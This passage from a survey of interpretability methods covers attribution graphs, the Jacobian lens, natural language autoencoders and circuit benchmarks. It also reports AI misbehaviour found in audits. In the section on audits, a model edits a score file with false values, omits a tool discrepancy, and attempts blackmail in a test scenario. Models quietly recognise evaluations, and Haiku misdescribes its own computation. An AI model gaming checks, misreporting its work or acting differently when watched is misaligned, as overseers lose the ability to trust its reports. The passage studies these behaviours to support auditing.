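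In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the corresponding word 70% of the time. One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead. This test shows that the model can write towards an ending chosen for it, but not whether it normally chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked a latent for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned.

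### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" showed two parallel paths, rather than the right-to-left addition with carrying that people usually use. In the path that estimates the sum, a latent for "about 36 plus about 60" feeds a latent for "about 92". In the path that computes the last digit, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds a latent for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

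The latents for pairs such as 6 and 9 work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs them. Before the threshold, a latent's input $f$ is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a latent responded to every pair that adds up to 5, both terms on the left would be positive, so at least one term on the right would be too. The latent would then also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. A single step therefore can't detect the sum, and the table entries provide the intermediate step.

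To test the two paths, the researchers flipped the sign of each group's activations. Flipping the "ends in 6" group suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with confidence. Flipping the "ends in 9" group gave 91. These results support the split into two paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict exactly which wrong digit will appear. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 would suggest 92 rather than 91.

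The same table entry was also active in unexpected places, such as astronomical tables and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the team replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is more impressive than the arithmetic tests and comes close to L6, because the effect of changing the latent in one kind of text could be predicted from its role in another.

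Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had found the answer. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. At least in this case, the model's explanation did not accurately describe its computation.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs show what information attention heads move from one position to another, but not why the heads attend where they do, which is sometimes the only interesting part. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction mechanism, which depends on the repeated "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods did better here.

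The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. For a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

An attention score depends on two positions at once, which makes it harder to trace. If the activations at the two positions are sums of latent directions $d_i$ and $e_j$ with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score before scaling is

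$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(d_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,e_j).$$

Haiku's largest CLT averages 235 active latents per token, so for each head and each pair of positions there could be up to about 55,000 pairs of latents to consider.

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a follow-up from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to the graphs. Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. The graphs become easier to follow because fewer components connect any two latents. But they describe the fine-tuned model, which may not work the same way as the original.

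### Chosen cases and hand-made groups

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which weren't a random sample of what people ask Claude. The published cases come from that successful quarter, and the paper rightly describes them as existence proofs and a biased sample. They show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or works through an intermediate state, but not how often it does, because a graph can fail even when the mechanism is there.

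Tracing can fail for several reasons besides attention. In one obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To find these latents, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

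People also decide what the nodes mean and which ones to group together. Some grouping is unavoidable because the dictionary splits concepts more finely than the explanations require. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Some of their groups include polysemantic latents, such as one in the "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They did not measure how sound the groups were.

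A latent's label can be wrong even when it is easy to check. For addition, the researchers could plot a latent's response to all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Before they did, they thought the entry for 6 and 9 was a latent that detects any sum ending in 5. No such complete plot exists for refusal or medical symptoms.

The team fixed the labels and groups for the Haiku cases before measuring the effects of interventions, which helped them avoid fitting their interpretations to the results. However, they often chose the strength of an intervention by trial and error, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A broader test across 20 prompts is more reassuring, since the influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated well (0.72) with the effect of actually removing the first. One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement and the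 original model had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Readers can easily conclude more from a case than it supports. In one of the Haiku studies, the model has to suggest what else to ask a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. The graph runs through latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a bile duct disorder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, treats this as evidence that the model took an "understanding-like" route rather than a superficial one, though it notes that the graph is approximate. That reading is fair for this prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues chose a simple case with textbook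 symptoms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles unclear ones.

### Open models and automatic labels

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have to look for the same mechanisms in open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library for building attribution graphs. The library also runs on the website Neuronpedia, and Anthropic released it along with graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds a library for training the transcoders.

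Training CLTs is still a large obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100 GPU, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. Barez and colleagues found few published applications as of late 2026, including a study of how models compare numbers and another of how they represent several languages.

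The state-capital circuit has the best independent support. Arora and colleagues also found it among the plain neurons of a Llama model, so the two-step path can't simply be a product of the CLT. However, Arora's team knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had reported, and both teams grouped the units by hand.

Several projects try to reduce this reliance on judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million latents. A language model writes four or five variants of a prompt that keep its structure but change its content, for example by replacing Dallas with another city. If a latent stays active after that change, it probably doesn't represent Dallas. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which also processes images, but human experts still choose the final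 circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) does something similar for image generators.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process for a set of questions about state capitals. It records which inputs activate each unit and which outputs the unit promotes, sorts the units into 64 groups by these profiles, and has a language model describe each group. The study compared language-model descriptions with human ones, using the groups that people had made for the Texas circuit. The comparison favored the language model because only the best of its 20 attempts at each description counted.

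## Reading the hidden state of deployed models in words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt, and people have to label their latents. A quicker way to inspect an activation is to translate it directly into words. Some methods return a ranked list of words, and others return whole sentences. Anthropic has used both kinds on its commercial Claude models.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

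The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at a middle layer and treats it as the output of the last layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This works fairly well in late layers, where the remaining layers add little to the stream. In earlier layers, the model may store a concept along a direction that the unembedding doesn't read, and the list is mostly noise.

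Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the later layers do to each direction. A small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ causes a change in the final stream at position $t'$. To a first approximation, a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, converts one change into the other. This matrix differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

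$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t\le t'}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L}(t')}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell}(t)}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The sum covers 1,000 excerpts $p$ of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then reads an activation as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

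If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Suppose a model has two dimensions, and the unembedding reads "chair" from the first and "spider" from the second. A middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers add (0, 3) in response. The logit lens gives "chair" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the J-lens gives "chair" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 3.

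Averaging over many texts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one prompt. For example, the "spider" direction may raise the logit for "8" in a question about legs. Such prompt-specific effects should largely cancel in the average, while the direction's tendency to make the word "spider" more likely, as the next word or later in the text, remains.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. It tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On one prompt whose answer is "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains that a trained map learns everything that correlates with the current activation,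 including what later layers will compute from it. The J-lens instead uses a Jacobian, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation.

### The J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction in layer $\ell$ that belongs to one vocabulary entry. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, and together they can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of them can produce with positive weights:

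$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k,$$

where $k$ is usually at most 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which a search algorithm finds approximately. At most 10% of the variance in the activations lies in this component. In the layers where the lens works, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, though several may describe one idea.

To test whether these vectors matter, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along each of two vectors, swap the two numbers, and leave the rest of the activation, which is at right angles to both vectors, unchanged.

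In the first test, the researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens shows "Soccer", and the model says "Soccer". When the researchers swap in "Rugby", it says "Rugby". This result is close to guaranteed, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A second test is less circular. The researchers tell the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activations, and they add the "lightning" vector while it reads the question. In most trials with such vectors, the model names the planted concept when asked but doesn't say the word earlier in its reply.

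The evidence for deliberate control is more mixed. When Sonnet was asked to think of citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the J-lens list in several layers. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. But for concepts and sums like these, mentioning the target in the prompt had almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about a concept hardly suppressed it. The only instruction that pushed a concept well below the level produced by a mention was telling the model that the concept was irrelevant. The models therefore do have some control, mainly to suppress concepts.

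### Silent reasoning

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

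These swaps might work only because the "ant" vector already contains some "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate step worked about 17% earlier, which supports the view that the model really computes the answer in two steps. The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has two hidden steps, gives similar evidence. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list in Opus 4.5 in that order, and activation patching found the same layers important for each.

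Gurnee and colleagues also built concept directions by averaging activations instead of using the J-lens, and split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The table shows how often a swap moved the intended word into the top five when the model named an item, or to first place when it answered a two-step question.

| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
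|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance of the directions in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second, but produces most of the effect. This is strong evidence of causal deployment (L5), and the second column is more convincing because the swapped word is not the answer.

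Swaps succeeded less often when the same swap had to work for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which swapping "France" for "China" correctly changes the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap.

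### What survives without the J-space

The model uses some information without the J-space. After a Spanish–French swap in the J-space, Sonnet says a Spanish passage is in French and names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. Line lengths, which an earlier section described as a curve in activation space, follow the same pattern. Numbers appear in the J-lens when the model has to state a line's length, and swapping them changes its answer, but none appear when it only has to break lines in the right place.

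Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was about to output, so that the test wouldn't block the answer itself. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they used the widest range of layers, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

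Any kind of damage may affect long answers more, since mistakes accumulate. That can't explain the failures on two-step questions, which need only a short answer.

Removing J-lens vectors also made the models' accounts of their own "stream of consciousness" flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on their accounts of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the result isn't evidence that the models feel anything.

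### Limits of the lens and of the workspace analogy

The J-lens has a vector only for concepts with a single-token name. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The researchers partly solved this with a "template lens", which averages activations from just before a chosen word and so also works for longer words. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer. A word list also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts.

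In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could express in words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to detect them. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it from a small shared store to many specialised systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper. The theory predicts "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the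 other. This fits the theory, though any network that sorts its inputs into categories might behave the same way. The analogy is weaker elsewhere, because a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass and the paper doesn't identify separate specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

The commissioned review finds strong evidence for a working memory that stores intermediate results, but describes the J-lens as only an approximate way to read it. According to the review, the J-lens is likely to miss some concepts and report others that are absent, and errors are likely to cause more trouble when researchers change activations than when they only read them.

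### The J-lens on open models

Outside researchers can test the lens on open models through Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a web interface that covers models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The results so far are uneven:

- *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that J-lens directions have more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions in every model tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, the directions of greatest variance matched the J-lens on one measure, the size of the effect, after the first five.
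- *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions dominate the Jacobian, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise.
- *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models. The J-lens did worse in every layer of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium.

The GPT-2 result is limited evidence against the J-lens, because it mainly measures how well each lens predicts the next token, and the J-lens also came last on this measure in Claude. The J-lens did no better in GPT-2 at predicting the following five tokens. That result is harder to discount, but the test used at most 150 excerpts, and the logit lens works unusually well on that model family.

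A reader of the review also tested whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5 7B's answers followed a hint without mentioning it. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so it remains unproven that the lens adds much to reading the transcript.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

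A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

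$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method needs no labels, but its bottleneck is a paragraph instead of a list of latents.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

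The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. Applying it to every token of a long transcript is therefore impractical.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Several tests suggest that the plain meaning of the descriptions carries real information. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a secret code. The descriptions can also guide interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the "grab it" couplet from the previous section, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and steered the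 model with the difference. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements. The NLA's description of a passage about Korean history included a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so this test can't reliably identify a false claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

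All these checks test statements about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Nobody knows the error rate for statements about what the model intends or suspects, and those matter most in an audit.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is at fault. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every activation about a certain period of Korean history, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn which activation this sentence stands for and reconstruct it well, even though the sentence is often false. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. This objection is logically sound, and the false statements show that it applies in practice. It doesn't cancel the evidence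 from steering, which tests the descriptions in another way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) concludes that researchers should judge each claim in a description separately.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward can also fail to distinguish texts that describe different states. For example, if one text fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits activations at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the best single guess for both is (0, 0), with the same error, so both texts earn the same reward. The paper's version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a text. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims. With ordinary training, false claims increased in these models, whereas their rate stayed flat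 in Claude.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint misled the model, and catch a silent fabrication. All scores rose early in the NLAs' training, but some later fell. Giving the NLA activations from several layers and positions improved the results.

### Use in audits

Anthropic used NLAs when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, mainly to find out why the model had behaved oddly. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer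 had not.

In another case, a calculation tool had been rigged to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this explanation. In both cases the researchers took a hypothesis from the NLA's descriptions and confirmed it by other means.

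A more difficult use is to detect whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the hidden state at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The flagged share fell or stayed the same when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, but it doesn't give the probability that the model suspects a test.

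Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine whether such suspicion affects behaviour. In the blackmail test described earlier, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%.

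The review suggests a simpler explanation, that the intervention only stops the model from writing words such as "test", and their absence changes what it writes next. This probably doesn't fully explain the effect. In about 50 of the original runs, the model didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, three or four of those runs should have included blackmail, but none did.

The lens has also picked up signs of dishonesty. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens as the model typed the false values. Such a reading is a good reason to inspect a transcript, but its absence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, just as fluent Spanish does. Researchers have also tried both tools on models with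 deliberately planted aims, so they know what the tools should find.

### From full explanations to nearer-term problems

None of these audits required a complete account of the model's computation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that producing such an account was no longer its main goal. The team had found progress towards full reverse-engineering disappointing, and current models already showed behaviour worth studying for safety. It now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures success on a task with a checkable result.

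## Testing the methods on models whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms Claude or Llama use, so researchers can check a proposed circuit only against further experiments on the same model. To measure how often their methods go wrong, they need models whose mechanism they chose.

### Building a circuit into a transformer

The simplest approach is to write an algorithm as a program and compile it into weights with a tool called Tracr. The tiny transformer described earlier, which calculates the fraction of "x" characters, was compiled this way. We know its circuit with certainty, but it is very different from a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition.

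Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the steps of compiled programs. They assigned each step to an attention head or MLP block in the new model. Suppose a program calculates 3x + 2, and one component has to supply 3x. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

1. The model gives the wrong answer. For x = 1, it should return 5.
2. The assigned component doesn't do its job. If its activation comes from a run with x = 4, the model should return 12 + 2 = 14.
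3. A component outside the circuit affects the answer. If its activation comes from the run with x = 4, the model should still return 5.

Earlier work used only the first two penalties, so one spare component could add x to the output while another subtracted it. The model would pass the first two tests, but swapping only the component that adds x would change the answer from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit affected the output when they left out the third penalty.

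InterpBench contains 86 models. One of them implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small, and the others implement compiled programs. Many of the models have spare attention heads, which a circuit search can wrongly include.

### Scoring a search against the known circuit

A discovery method ranks the model's edges by importance. Its score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Suppose two of five edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks them first and third. The circuit edge ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of a circuit edge and one outside it, so the score is 0.83.

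On 16 of the models, ACDC (the pruning method described earlier) and EAP-IG (the gradient method) did about equally well, while plain attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. An earlier comparison of ACDC and subnetwork probing, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, couldn't show which was better, so using models with known circuits does make it easier to tell methods apart.

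### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In ordinary models, researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is the better one. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinarily trained models: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (subnetwork probing applied to edges) with 30 random seeds per task, which produced 1,680 circuits.

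For each circuit, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They replaced the signals on excluded edges with signals from other prompts (resampling), with averages or with zeros. On 100 further prompts, they used only resampling and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the task with years, they counted valid answers instead. The table compares pairs of circuits from the same method and task. It shows the share of pairs that are misranked, meaning that the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the second measure.

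| Method | Ordinary models: resampling / averages / zeros | InterpBench: resampling / averages / zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% / 23.1% / 44.1% | 7.2% / 10.8% / 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% / 46.2% / 37.6% | 2.5% / 2.4% / 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% / 25.2% / 39.9% | 8.4% / 25.6% / 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% / 18.8% / 42.9% | 16.2% / 15.4% / 38.9% |

A small example shows how the replacement values can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its logit difference is

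$$y = g\,d + 0.5\,e.$$

The signal $d$ is +1 or −1 and always indicates the right answer. The signal $e$ is a crude cue that is right on 80% of prompts, and $g$ is 2 on every prompt. Circuit A keeps only the edge carrying $d$, and circuit B keeps only the edge carrying $e$.

With resampling, $g$ is still 2, so circuit A always gives the right answer. Circuit B receives $d$ from an unrelated prompt and is right half the time. With zeros, $g$ is 0, so circuit A assigns the two answers equal probability, while circuit B follows the cue and is right on 80% of prompts. Circuit B's KL divergence from the full model is 0.28, compared with 0.38 for circuit A, so the worse circuit looks more faithful. Setting $g$ back to 2 lowers circuit A's divergence to about 0.01 and corrects the ranking.

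Geng and colleagues tried a similar repair on 100 misranked pairs. They restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded edges, trying up to 50 random selections of edges per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This supports their explanation that replacing signals distorts the conditions in which a circuit works. The evidence is weaker than the 96 successes suggest, because each pair had up to 50 attempts and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit should have computed itself.

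Misranking with resampling also needs another explanation, because both measures then use the same kind of replacement. One measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers. A circuit can lower the model's confidence from 95% to 60% on every prompt without changing any answers, and a nearly exact circuit can change an answer by moving its probability from 51% to 49%.

These mistakes usually make little difference. In the ordinary models, the misranked circuits found with resampling matched the full model on only one or two fewer prompts in 100, on average, so chance may account for some of the misrankings. Using zeros is riskier, as a separate test showed. Geng and colleagues generated circuits for comparing years by randomly swapping some edges of the published circuit for edges outside it. Scoring with zeros misranked 53% of the pairs of circuits, and in those pairs the higher-scoring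 circuit did worse by about 26 percentage points on average.

"Better" here means closer to the model's answers, which is not the same as closer to its mechanism. In nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the full model slightly more often than the built-in circuit did (99.8% versus 97.3% in one model). The built-in circuits include every outgoing edge of their components, so an EAP-IG circuit of the same size may contain the edges that matter plus other useful ones.

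### Several explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation at all. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. The criteria failed to do so in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
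- One circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms passed the causal tests on one network.
- One algorithm matched several different subspaces of the network.

Take a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is on. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

and answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above 0.5. On one account, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on. On another, it only registers whether at least one is on, and the network answers "yes" if that holds and $h_2$ is off. Swapping either neuron's activation between any two inputs gives the answer that both accounts predict.

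Measuring the value before the threshold can distinguish the two accounts. If $h_1$ comes from a run with both inputs on, and the original run has only one on, this value rises from 1 to 2, which only the first account predicts. Stricter tests can therefore rule out some explanations, though they may leave others.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two accounts correctly predict the effect of every intervention an engineer wants to make, the engineer can use either. Removing gender-related latents from the profession classifier, for example, didn't require knowing that the latents gave the only valid description of it.

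This is a good reply for interventions that someone can test. It is weaker for claims about untested situations, where two accounts that have agreed so far may disagree. The two algorithms proposed for modular addition, for example, agreed on most tests. An auditor who wants to know what a model will do in an unusual situation needs the account that still holds there.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

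The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods mostly on ordinary models, so it measures success by interventions rather than by comparison with a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks and the results of a public competition. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions.

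In the circuit track, each method produces nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB calculates the normalised faithfulness of each circuit, then computes two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better). CMD is the area between that curve and the full model's faithfulness of 1 (lower is better).

The two scores can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness values of 0.5, 1 and 1, while another's have 1.5, 2 and 1. If each circuit counts equally, the second method has a better CPR (1.5 against 0.83) but a worse CMD (0.5 against 0.17). CMD is more useful for explaining the model, because it also penalises circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour.

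In the 2025 competition, averaging the edge scores of several methods gave the best overall CPR. One team got strong CMD results after discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) had reported first place on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6. A score this high requires many circuits to favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

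Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticised this kind of overshoot and reported a better CMD on the public test data with their own method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner scores sets of components together, and it can hold some later components at their original values so that backups can't take over. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, ordinary patching made the backup name movers look more important than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14). Holding some later components fixed gave the main ones the higher score (1.16 against 0.60).

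JuntaLearner also beat the released Matryoshka circuits on two new measures: how much performance the model loses when the circuit is disrupted, and how much of this damage is specific to the task. Which method ranks first therefore depends on the measure. Methods that need less compute are improving too. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects attribution patching for curvature and reports better CPR and CMD than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings.

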